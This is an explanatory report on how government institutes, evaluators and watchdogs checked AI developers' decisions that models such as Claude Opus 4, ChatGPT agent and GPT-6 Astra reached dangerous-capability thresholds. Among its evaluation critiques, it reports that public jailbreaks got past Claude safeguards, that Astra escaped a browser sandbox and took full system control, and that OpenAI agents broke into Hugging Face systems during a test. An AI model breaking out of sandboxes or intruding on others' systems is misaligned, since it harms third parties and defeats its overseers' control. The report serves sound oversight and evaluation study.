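# How outsiders checked AI developers' decisions that models had reached dangerous-capability thresholds

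## How capability thresholds work and who checks them

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google test new models for abilities that could help someone cause harm on a very large scale, for instance by making a biological weapon or breaking into well-protected computer systems. Each company has published a safety framework that sets out the levels of ability at which it will add stronger protections, and each decides for itself whether a model has reached one. From May 2025, several of them announced for the first time that a model had reached one of these levels, or that they could no longer rule this out, and released the model with added safeguards. Government institutes, testing organisations and watchdog groups have since tried to check those decisions, with very unequal access to the evidence.

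Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months, according to Anthropic's announcement of the third version of its policy (Anthropic, 2026). The frameworks were voluntary at first, but California, New York and the European Union have since started to require frontier developers to publish one. The companies still write the thresholds and judge their own models against them.

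### From threshold to safeguards

Under a framework, the company defines a capability threshold, tests its models against it, decides whether a model has reached it, and puts the required safeguards in place if it decides that one has.

OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) sets the company's High threshold at the point where a model could give "meaningful assistance to novice actors with basic relevant training" in creating biological or chemical threats. Staff test a model during training and again before release. A Safety Advisory Group of internal leaders assesses the remaining risk and the strength of the safeguards, then advises the company's leadership, which makes the decision under the oversight of a board committee. If a model reaches High, OpenAI holds it back until the company is confident that it has reduced the risk enough, which can mean delaying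 release, restricting who can use the model or disabling features. A higher threshold, Critical, covers capabilities that could open new routes to severe harm rather than amplify existing ones.

Everyone in that chain works for OpenAI or sits on its board. The step from test to decision is also the hardest to follow from outside. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a watchdog's commentary, points out that the framework contains no details of the capability tests, so a reader who knows the wording of a threshold still does not know what result would cross it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) similarly acknowledges that the company cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance on which evaluations will be decisive.

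### What the tests can show

Thresholds in biology mostly depend on uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. If novices with a model complete six steps of a harmless laboratory procedure, and novices with only a search engine complete four, the uplift is two steps. Such trials are slow and expensive, so developers rely on cheaper tests of the model alone.

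Those tests depend on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. A model that fails a programming task once may solve it on the twentieth try, so a tester who stops after the first try will underrate it. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) includes an October 2024 admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or keeping the best of many answers. The company judged the risk of serious underestimation to be low.

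Testers also need a helpful-only model, a version without the trained refusals, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. When an ordinary model refuses to answer a question about growing a virus, testers cannot tell whether it could have answered correctly, so they put the question to the helpful-only version, which will attempt an answer.

A rule-out evaluation is meant to show that a model is below a threshold. A written virology exam can serve as one because any model able to coach a novice through making a pathogen should pass it. A model that fails despite thorough efforts to draw out its best performance is therefore probably below the threshold. A rule-in evaluation is meant to show that a model is above the threshold, for example through a controlled trial in which novices with the model complete a full set of laboratory tasks that novices without it cannot.

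Exams and laboratory trials can leave it unclear whether a model has reached a threshold. The dangerous ability requires exam knowledge but also much more, so passing an exam proves little. A disappointing laboratory trial also proves little, because the participants may have used the model poorly. If a model passes every exam but has no clear trial result, it cannot be placed on either side of the threshold, and more exams will not settle the question. Anthropic describes its models as having reached this "zone of ambiguity" in biology. They pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those results are not strong evidence that the risk is high. Anthropic supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory to resolve this, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models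 are available by the time they finish.

### Why most first crossings were precautionary

When companies could not show that a model was below a threshold, they made a precautionary determination and treated it as above. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model needed AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, the company's stricter set of safeguards. It applied them anyway and kept the option of removing them if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold. The October 2024 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed this because it let the company release a model if either its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the ASL-3 safeguards were in place.

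OpenAI's two announcements about Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra, show that a developer needs much less proof to say it cannot rule out a capability than to say a model has it. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said that OpenAI could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. The company had reached that view the night before, from a few days of internal evaluations and the opinions of experts. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded on much stronger evidence that the model did meet the threshold. Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and used them to escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the host machine. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

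The claim that a model is *below* a threshold is the hardest to support, because the developer must show that no reasonable amount of effort would bring out the ability. An error in this claim also does the most harm, since a dangerous model is released without the safeguards meant for it, whereas a mistaken precautionary determination leaves users with some needless refusals. Outsiders with limited time therefore have good reason to check negative claims first, including those that accompany positive ones. When Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, for example, it also ruled out the need for anything stricter.

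Developers can also extend a negative finding from one model to another. In model summaries from October 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not reach the company's higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons or for autonomy, because Claude Opus 5.5 had not reached them and Sonnet was less capable on most tests. For the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, it ran only automated tests in biology and chemistry, without human experts or participants. The inference is reasonable, but any error in the finding about Opus 5.5 would carry over to the other two models.

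The margin between meeting and missing a threshold can be small, as it was with Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet that threshold is for AI to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have before. Anthropic's worked example starts from a ninefold yearly gain in effective scale, so doubling the pace would mean a gain of 9 × 9 = 81-fold in one year. In August 2026 the company reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit evaluator, calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of Anthropic's report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but says it is plausible that they had already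 crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". On 10 November Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

### Three separate questions for a checker

To check whether the capability finding is right, an outsider needs access to the model, preferably a helpful-only version, and enough time to elicit its capabilities properly. Failing that, they need the developer's raw results.

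Whether the safeguards are adequate is a separate question, and it becomes the more urgent one after a precautionary determination, because once a company accepts that a model may be dangerous, the case for releasing it rests on those safeguards. When Anthropic introduced ASL-3, it had two parts. Classifiers, separate models that screen inputs and outputs, were meant to limit universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that get past the safeguards on many harmful requests. More than 100 security controls guarded against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Outsiders can attack the classifiers through the ordinary product, but they need the company's cooperation to test the protection against theft. Published figures are only a partial substitute for outside testing. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, for example, Astra refused 91.5% of requests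 and its predecessor refused 59%, a large improvement, but a reader cannot tell from the percentages how hard the attacks were.

The remaining question is whether the company followed its own policy, and the evidence for that is documents and dates. Anthropic's review of its first year under its policy found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late. Compliance can be a weak test, though, because the company can change the policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before the release of Claude Opus 4. Its only change was to a footnote, which now excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. A developer can also follow its policy fully and still have weak safeguards or misjudge the model.

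### Who the outsiders are

Two government institutes do most of the official testing. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a research body within the British government. Its counterpart in the US Commerce Department is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which by October 2026 had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both can receive models before release and draw on government knowledge of weapons that private testers lack. They do not always publish their findings.

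The two bodies first published joint results in late 2024, when each was still called the AI Safety Institute. They reported on pre-deployment tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and of OpenAI's o1 in December, comparing each model with earlier ones in biology, cybersecurity and software development. In the Claude tests, the US institute found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases.

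Third-party evaluators, which work outside government, include METR, which studies how well models can act and do research on their own; SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation; and FAR.AI, a research group that attacks safeguards to find their weak points. They see what a developer agrees to show them, on terms that vary by case. For its November 2026 review, METR received extensive non-public data. In return, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published text, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings relied on the removed material.

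Watchdogs usually have only the developer's own account, given in its public frameworks, the model reports that accompany releases, and whatever else it has to file. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the policy institute GovAI, welcomed Anthropic's newer forms of reporting but noted that they still relied largely on self-reporting. Close reading of public documents can still reveal new information. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's securities filing, spotted the new determination on AI research in the third, and found no separate announcement of it in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

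### The frameworks in late 2026

Anthropic has changed its framework the most. Until February 2026, the policy tied each threshold to an AI Safety Level. Version 3.0 replaced these levels with a table listing, for each threshold, what Anthropic plans to do and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. This leaves fewer firm promises for anyone checking the company's compliance. However, Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and must submit it to external review in certain circumstances. Version 3.4, in force since July, was still current on 2 December according to Anthropic (2026).

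Anthropic has also changed the terms it uses in its model summaries. A model now reaches the "CB-1" threshold if it could substantially help someone with only basic technical training produce known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. It reaches "CB-2" if it can stand in for the scarce experts otherwise needed to develop novel ones. "ASL-3" is still the name of a set of protections. Anthropic says Claude Opus 5.5 has ASL-3 protections and treats it "as having CB-1 capabilities". It has ruled out CB-2 for that model but gives it broader safeguards that also restrict some biology research.

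OpenAI still works from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), though a revision is coming. Since May 2026, a separate document has covered its legal duties in California and the EU. In July 2026, OpenAI agents running a cybersecurity evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which showed that a model could do damage before its release. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which OpenAI published that August, committed the company to extending the framework from deployment to training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, went further. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards.

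On 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up.

### First determinations, by date

The first four entries concern biological or chemical weapons.

- **22 May 2025:** Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution.
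- **17 July 2025:** OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology, also as a precaution.
- **1 August 2025:** Google reports that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think may have reached its first threshold for help with such weapons.
- **20 August 2025:** xAI publishes a model report for Grok 4, on sale since July, that acknowledges possibly dangerous knowledge and describes filters against weapons-related misuse.
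- **February 2026:** OpenAI for the first time treats a model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High in cybersecurity.
- **1 September 2026:** OpenAI finds that Astra meets the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, and releases it two days later.
- **10 November 2026:** Anthropic declares its threshold for automated AI research met, on the strength of expected future models.

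## Claude Opus 4 and Anthropic's ASL-3 decision, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 on 22 May 2025. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution and ruled out that the model needed the stricter ASL-4 safeguards. It also ruled out that Sonnet 4 needed ASL-3, and released it under ASL-2, the company's baseline protections. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for both models gives the evidence in more than thirty pages of test results.

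The most important threshold for ASL-3 was CBRN-3, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached it if it could significantly help people with a basic science background obtain, make or use such weapons. Under the policy then in force, Anthropic measured that help against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they had money and up to a year but no specialist knowledge. CBRN-4, the threshold for ASL-4, concerned help for states. A model would reach it by bringing a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists close to the level of a world-class state weapons programme. The policy required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below.

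Anthropic had largely decided how to protect Opus 4 before it tested the finished model. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after launching its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that its next most advanced model would get stronger protections even if nobody had yet determined that it needed them. It wanted to have the safeguards ready early and start improving them in use. The tests therefore mattered more for the two negative findings, especially the one about Sonnet 4, which was released without the new classifiers.

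Anthropic's own staff made all of these determinations. Its Frontier Red Team collected the highest scores by any version of each model and wrote a capability report, which a second internal team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then made the final decision. The company consulted outside experts on the final results. It also committed in its policy to an outside review about once a year, but only of whether it had followed its procedures, so no outsider was formally responsible for judging whether a determination was correct.

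### What the outsiders did

Staff with biosecurity experience from the consultancy Deloitte spent three days red-teaming the models, questioning them as an adversary would. They tested the ordinary and helpful-only versions and wrote a detailed report on whether release without ASL-3 safeguards would meaningfully raise the risk. The card summarises their findings in three sentences. Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of acquiring a biological weapon. Sonnet 4 had improved in some parts, but not enough to increase harm. Both models still made critical errors that would have stopped many real attempts. Deloitte also graded the uplift trial, wrote a set of knowledge questions and helped design two long virology tasks.

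SecureBio mostly contributed tests, which Anthropic then ran. It worked on the virology tasks with Deloitte and Signature Science. It also supplied a virology exam with images, a set of questions on creative biological engineering, and a test of whether a model could get past the safety screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. No model fully completed the screening test.

On the virology exam, human experts had averaged 22.1%, and all three Claude models that Anthropic compared did better. Anthropic therefore called the exam saturated. Ho and Berg (2025) of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, doubted this in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They pointed out that the best score any model had then reached was 43.8%, which left plenty of room to tell stronger models from weaker ones. They are right that the exam could still measure progress, but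 once the models had outscored the experts, it could no longer help rule out dangerous capabilities.

The UK AI Security Institute and the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, jointly tested Opus 4 before release. The card covers this work in four sentences in its closing part on third-party assessments. It says that the institutes made independent assessments of catastrophic risks from weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous AI, that they were to receive a lightly redacted copy of the capability report, and that such work complements Anthropic's own. The passage includes no scores or findings and doesn't indicate whether the institutes agreed with Anthropic's determinations. It also doesn't mention Sonnet 4, which Anthropic cleared for release without the new safeguards.

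The institutes also supplied much of what Anthropic knew about chemical weapons, because the company put biology first and ran no chemical tests of its own. For nuclear and radiological weapons, it relied on the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and its formal partner since February 2024. To protect secret information, the agency gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance from its tests, and Anthropic does not publish the results. Readers can therefore examine the biological part of the determination but have to take the chemical, nuclear and radiological parts on trust.

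Outside testers had a clearer effect on the safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025) reports that both institutes tested versions of the new classifiers before release and that the company changed its defences to address the weaknesses they found. Anthropic also paid members of the public to look for universal jailbreaks. They had found one by the release date, according to Perrigo's TIME article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*. Anthropic fixed the flaw and paid its finder $25,000.

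Anthropic withheld some of its biology results and thresholds from the public because it considered them too sensitive, but it shared its complete assessment with its outside red-teamers and pre-deployment testers. These groups were in a much better position to dispute Anthropic's determinations than anyone who had only the system card.

### The uplift trial

The most direct evidence about novices came from a controlled trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups could also use Claude and its research tools, without Claude's safeguards. The companies SepalAI and Mercor provided the participants, and Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

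The control group scored 25% on average, the Sonnet 4 group 42% and the Opus 4 group 63%. Anthropic expressed the uplift as a multiple of the control score, which gave 1.70 for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 for Opus 4. It had concluded from its threat analysis that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of 5 times or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would add significant risk.

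| | Control | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 | Top of acceptable range | Start of significant added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of control score | 1 | 1.70 | 2.53 | 2.8 | 5 |
| Average score | 25% | 42% | 63% | 70% | 125% |

As the last column shows, a fivefold uplift over the control group's 25% would have required a score of 125%, which is impossible on an ordinary percentage scale. Even if every participant with Claude had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only fourfold. A fivefold uplift would have been possible only if the control group had scored 20% or less.

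Ho and Berg noticed this soon after the release. They added that the card gives neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores, so readers cannot rule out an unusual scale on which 125% would make sense. They were also unsure what "raw uplift" meant. If it is the difference between the two groups' scores, then with a control score of 25%, the Claude group would need 105% to reach the 0.8 threshold. Ho and Berg suggested that it might instead be that difference divided by the Claude group's score. In that case 0.8 is equivalent to a fivefold increase, because a rise from 1 to 5 is a gain of 4, and 4 divided by 5 is 0.8. Under either definition, a perfect score of 100% from the Claude group would give an uplift of only 0.75.

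Zach Stein-Perlman, who analyses AI companies' safety claims, called this threshold "absurd", along with the one for Deloitte's knowledge questions. Anthropic explains in the card that written plans are a much weaker test than a real attempt, and that it adopted "a similar uplift threshold" for them to be conservative, which may explain the threshold. A fivefold increase is a sensible threshold for a real attempt, where help from a model might raise the chance of success from 1% to 5%. Anthropic may well have meant to be strict, but the control group scored 25%, and five times that is more than 100%, so the test could not have shown Opus 4 to be dangerous, however much the model helped.

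Anthropic did not follow the lower line either. Opus 4's 2.53 was within the acceptable range, so by the stated rule the trial should have counted towards clearing the model, but Anthropic judged the result too close to the line to rule out ASL-3. This was sensible given how small the groups were. Anthropic reported margins of 13 percentage points on both the control score and the Opus 4 score. The uplift would be 6.3 times if the true scores were 12% and 76%, and 1.3 times if they were 38% and 50%. Both combinations are unlikely, but they show that the gap between 2.53 and 2.8 means very little. The decision was cautious, but Anthropic reached it by judgement, and outsiders cannot tell from the published lines what result would have led to a different decision.

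Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, described the decision to TIME in similar terms. Perrigo reported him as saying that the company did not claim to know the model was risky, only that it was close enough that they could not rule out the risk. He also said the company's modelling suggested that someone might be able to synthesise something like COVID with the model's help. The trial gives only limited support for that claim. Every participant's plan contained critical failures, including the plans written with Opus 4, although Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) later reported that plans written with the Claude 4 models had substantially fewer.

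The two-day writing exercise also differed greatly from the threshold scenario, which assumes an attacker with funding and up to a year to work. More time might let people get more out of the model, or it might let the control group catch up. There was little evidence from real laboratories. Anthropic's 2024 laboratory pilot, which had eight participants and used fairly basic procedures, found no uplift. Everyone did surprisingly well, including those without Claude, which suggested that practical skill might be less of a barrier than many experts believed. A later randomised trial by the organisation Active Site also found no significant benefit. According to a summary of *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, 5.2% of participants with AI completed a demanding laboratory workflow, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. These results are a reason to doubt that better plans lead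 to better laboratory work. But so few people in either group of the Active Site trial finished that a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

Despite their criticisms, Ho and Berg thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3. The tests did not show that amateurs could build a weapon with Claude's help, but they made it too plausible for the company to dismiss. Anthropic had also given critics more information to examine than its competitors had. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and listed only Anthropic as having reported a trial of this kind.

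In September 2025, Anthropic was still calling its decision on Opus 4 precautionary. By contrast, the June 2026 essay *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic's model report for the later Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 stated that the model met CB-1, the newer threshold for help with known weapons.

### Clearing Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic needed to show that Sonnet 4 was far enough below the CBRN-3 threshold, and the test results support this less strongly than the company's conclusion suggests. Besides the uplift trial, the main biology tests with numerical thresholds had the following results.

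| Test | Anthropic's line | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long virology task 1 | Below 0.50 rules out ASL-3, above 0.80 rules it in | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Long virology task 2 | Same as task 1 | 0.635 | 0.720 |
| Virology exam with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |
| Weapons-knowledge questions answered better than experts | 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Laboratory biology questions, four sets | Human level on all four | Close to human level on three | Human level or better on three |

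In the long virology tasks, a model works through a complex process on its own, and Anthropic counts its performance over five attempts. A model that scores below 0.50, the rule-out threshold, is clear of the ASL-3 threshold, and one that scores above 0.80, the rule-in threshold, has reached it. Scores in between require additional evaluation, and both of Sonnet 4's were in this range. Anthropic said it believed the model remained below the rule-in threshold. That is true, but to clear a model, a developer has to show that it is below the rule-out threshold. In its report on the ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic went further and wrote that Sonnet 4's improvements "did not approach the ASL-3 thresholds of concern", although one of the model's scores, 0.635, was roughly halfway between the rule-out and rule-in thresholds.

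Opus 4 scored 0.83 on the first task, above the rule-in line. Anthropic said the result increased its concern but did not treat it as enough to conclude that the model had reached the threshold. This did not affect the safeguards, which were the same for a precautionary determination as for a definite one.

The other tests could in principle have served as the additional evaluation needed in the middle zone. The strongest evidence for Anthropic's conclusion is Deloitte's red-teaming, in which experts found Sonnet 4 similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Sonnet 3.7 was already on public sale under ASL-2, so a model of similar ability would add little new danger. This argument depends on whether the earlier decision to clear Sonnet 3.7 was sound.

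In the uplift trial, Sonnet 4's result of 1.70 was well within the acceptable range and only a little above Sonnet 3.7's 1.53 under Deloitte's updated rubric. But the participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the one it released, so the trial it relied on for the release probably underestimated the model. The company described the results as initial and planned more testing, which it did not expect to change the determination.

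Deloitte's 33 knowledge questions are less useful than they seem. Anthropic's threshold was outperforming human experts with PhDs in the relevant fields on more than 80% of the questions, or at least 27. Sonnet 4 did so on 17, which Anthropic called "well below the threshold of concern". Stein-Perlman's objection is understandable here, because CBRN-3 is about giving significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree. A model that answers half of a set of questions about biological weapons better than specialists might already do that. Anthropic used the model as a stand-in for a novice with AI assistance, so its threshold required the assisted novice to outperform specialists on the great majority of the questions.

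The knowledge test is weak evidence for clearing Sonnet 4 for another reason. Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both scored 17, and Anthropic could not clear Opus 4. Two older Claude models scored 18. Anthropic considered the scoring unreliable because people had graded the answers by hand.

Stein-Perlman also objected that Anthropic did not say which results its conclusion depended on, and that it relied on comparisons with Opus 4, though a model can be weaker than Opus 4 and still be dangerous. The evidence supports Anthropic's ranking of Sonnet 4 below Opus 4, since Sonnet 4 did worse in the red-teaming, the uplift trial and both virology tasks. It is much weaker evidence of how far Sonnet 4 was from the threshold, which is what the policy required Anthropic to establish.

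### Ruling out ASL-4

Anthropic said it could confidently rule out ASL-4 for Opus 4. In biology, it argued that the model did no better than Sonnet 3.7 on the kind of work that would help experts develop new weapons.

Part of the evidence came from SecureBio's set of creative biology questions. Opus 4 averaged 0.45 and Sonnet 3.7 averaged 0.41, a difference smaller than the margins of error. The test had no pass mark and no finished human baseline, though SecureBio's researchers expected experts to score about 10%, far below both models. Opus 4's score rose to 0.81 when Anthropic counted only the best of thirty answers to each question. The company preferred the average because an attacker would not know which answer was right. It acknowledged that the test was a weak signal and did not treat it as strong grounds for ruling out ASL-4.

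Anthropic developed six further tasks in computational biology with the AI company Faculty, whose specialists also helped review the models' work. On four of the six, every model was clearly below the lower line. On one of the other two, half of the Claude 4 models' outputs were above it, and on the last a substantial number were. Anthropic found that models could do well on some tasks by looking up published answers or remembering them from training, which is weak evidence that they can do new research. This explanation is reasonable, but it also means that those tasks did not measure what Anthropic designed them to measure.

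The remaining evidence came from one outside expert in bioengineering and biosecurity, who questioned helpful-only versions of the models over two days. The expert found that Opus 4 gave some uplift in at least one place but was about as capable as the helpful-only Sonnet 3.7, and was unlikely to help experts to a worrying degree. Together, the results make it plausible that Opus 4 was well short of CBRN-4, but judging by what is public, confidence in that conclusion depends heavily on this one expert's assessment.

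ASL-4 also had a threshold for AI research, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at Anthropic. The company asked four of its researchers whether Opus 4 could do this, and all four said no. Anthropic's line for an earlier checkpoint was solving more than half of 42 difficult software problems, and the model solved an average of 16.6. On a data-processing task that METR had published, it succeeded in about 33% of attempts, above the 20% line, and Anthropic stopped using that task to rule anything out. None of the outside evidence on autonomy in the card came with published findings. METR later reviewed Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), a separate study of whether Opus 4 might sabotage its users or developers.

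### The promise to define ASL-4 first

Anthropic committed in its original policy of September 2023 to defining ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. On the day Opus 4 was released, the freelance journalist Garrison Lovely accused the company of abandoning that promise in *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025). Lovely argued that Anthropic was treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model although its current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

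An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had redefined the levels as sets of safeguards. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely accepted this but answered that the original promise had been more specific. It had also covered "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show when a model was nearing the next level, and the new policy did not contain them.

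The policy's changelog confirms Lovely's claim that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to define evaluations for the next level by the time it developed models at the current one. Under version 2.1, dated 31 March 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had decided not to keep the commitment because dangerous capabilities do not fall neatly into levels. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The change came less than two months before the release of Claude Opus 4, which would have tested the commitment. Anthropic disclosed the change, but not prominently. Its web page on the policy's history described the changes in version 2.1 as ["minor updates"], and Lovely found the removal discussed only in a marked-up document linked from that page.

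A reader commenting on the article suggested that Anthropic might not have broken its promise, because it had not determined that Opus 4 was over the ASL-3 threshold and so perhaps had not yet "reached" ASL-3. This reading fits the wording, but it would let a company put off the duty for as long as it left its determination unfinished. It is also in tension with Anthropic's own rule that a model it cannot clear should be treated as over the threshold.

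Anthropic's policy described CBRN-4 in words but left the safeguards it would require to "a future update". If the tests had shown that Opus 4 needed ASL-4 protections, Anthropic would have had no published set to apply. It made the tests public only in the system card, alongside the results, and the creative biology questions and the expert's review had no fixed pass mark. If the company had published its warning-sign tests beforehand, as it originally promised, outsiders could have compared the results with a standard chosen before Anthropic knew how Opus 4 would do.

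Lovely also asked what a commitment was worth if the company could withdraw it without public scrutiny. The spokesperson denied that Anthropic could change the policy at any time, and pointed to the rule that the board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the company set up to hold itself accountable. That procedure can slow a change, but it gives outsiders no power to prevent one. As Perrigo noted, Anthropic also judged its own compliance, and the only penalty for breaking the policy was possible damage to its reputation.

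## ChatGPT agent and OpenAI's first High rating in biology, July 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025 and treated it as High capability in biology and chemistry, the first time it had given a product that rating. The agent combines two earlier tools, one for long research tasks and one for operating a web browser, and can also run code and write reports. OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is its definition of High. It applied the safeguards for that rating as a precaution.

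OpenAI reasoned that small improvements add up. It considered its earlier models already close to High, and the agent was somewhat better. A developer that checks only whether each new model is much more dangerous than the last can end up well past the threshold after several small increases in danger.

OpenAI had released o3 in April without treating it as High. Zach Stein-Perlman, who had criticised Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4, argued in *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* that OpenAI had never ruled out the same danger in o3. The model had outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI had not explained why o3 would give novices no meaningful help.

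OpenAI's own tests showed little difference between the two models. On 350 virology questions from SecureBio, the agent did no better than earlier models, all of which beat the human average of 40%. On 108 questions about faulty laboratory protocols, it scored highest but below the median expert's 42%. On a test of practical know-how that rarely appears in print, every model beat 63%, the score of a PhD expert at the 80th percentile, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI did not say what result on any of these tests would have counted as High capability.

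Some press coverage treated OpenAI's precautionary rating as a finding about what the model could do. Nolan (2025) wrote in the Fortune article *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid* that the rating meant the model could give novices meaningful assistance. OpenAI's staff had been more careful, though they sounded worried. Nolan quoted Boaz Barak, a member of the company's technical staff, as saying that OpenAI could not be sure the model would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but that releasing it without strong safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

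### Outside tests of capability

The best evidence that the agent could do more than o3 came from SecureBio. Eight of its staff used a helpful-only version through the ChatGPT platform. They found it about as capable as o3 on most tasks and better on those that required finding and combining many sources. According to OpenAI, they thought this gave the agent some new abilities that would be particularly useful to a malicious actor.

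The clearest result came from World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of knowledge that very few scientists have. SecureBio picked ten questions that required a thorough literature search and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, against an average of 1.5 for o3 over ten runs. With only ten questions, a model with o3's average chance of answering each one correctly would still get four or more right about one time in twenty.

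OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that o3 averaged 44.1% on the whole test, so the ten questions were much harder for it than the rest. They were a sensible way to find out whether better searching let the agent answer questions that o3 could not, but they don't measure how much better the agent was overall. On SecureBio's virology test, where searching helped less, the agent answered the ten control questions and failed all fifteen hard ones, much as o3 did.

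During two further tests, one on handling dangerous human pathogens and one on molecular biology, the agent stopped working through long chains of searching, reasoning and running code. It began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds, and its scores fell below o3's. OpenAI, which ran the product, describes this in its report only as an "apparent change" in how the agent worked. It does not say what changed or report repeating the tests.

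A tester who had run only those two tests would have concluded that the agent was weaker than o3. SecureBio noticed the problem because the answers suddenly came much faster, but it could easily have missed a subtler change, such as a lower limit on the number of searches. When outsiders test an unfinished system through its ordinary interface, the developer can alter it at any time, so they need a fixed version, or at least a record of changes, to know which version produced a score. Low scores are the bigger worry, because a developer could use them to argue that a model is below a threshold.

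SecureBio had better testing conditions for GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August. It tested dated snapshots of the main reasoning model through the API and ran each evaluation ten times.

| | Virology | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | World-Class Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (13 July) | 41.4% | 53.7% | 48.0% | 47.6% |
| GPT-5, helpful-only (26 July) | 37.7% | 42.9% | 48.2% | 46.6% |
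| o3 | 42.0% | 58.3% | 49.2% | 44.1% |
| Human experts | 22.6% | 30.8% | 32.4% | not given |

The helpful-only version scored almost 11 percentage points lower than the ordinary one on the pathogen test. Refusals were rare or absent on these tests, so removing them could do little to raise scores, and the training that removes them may have reduced accuracy somewhat. The two versions also had different dates, which could explain part of the gap. Because a helpful-only version can score lower than the ordinary one, a careful tester should run both.

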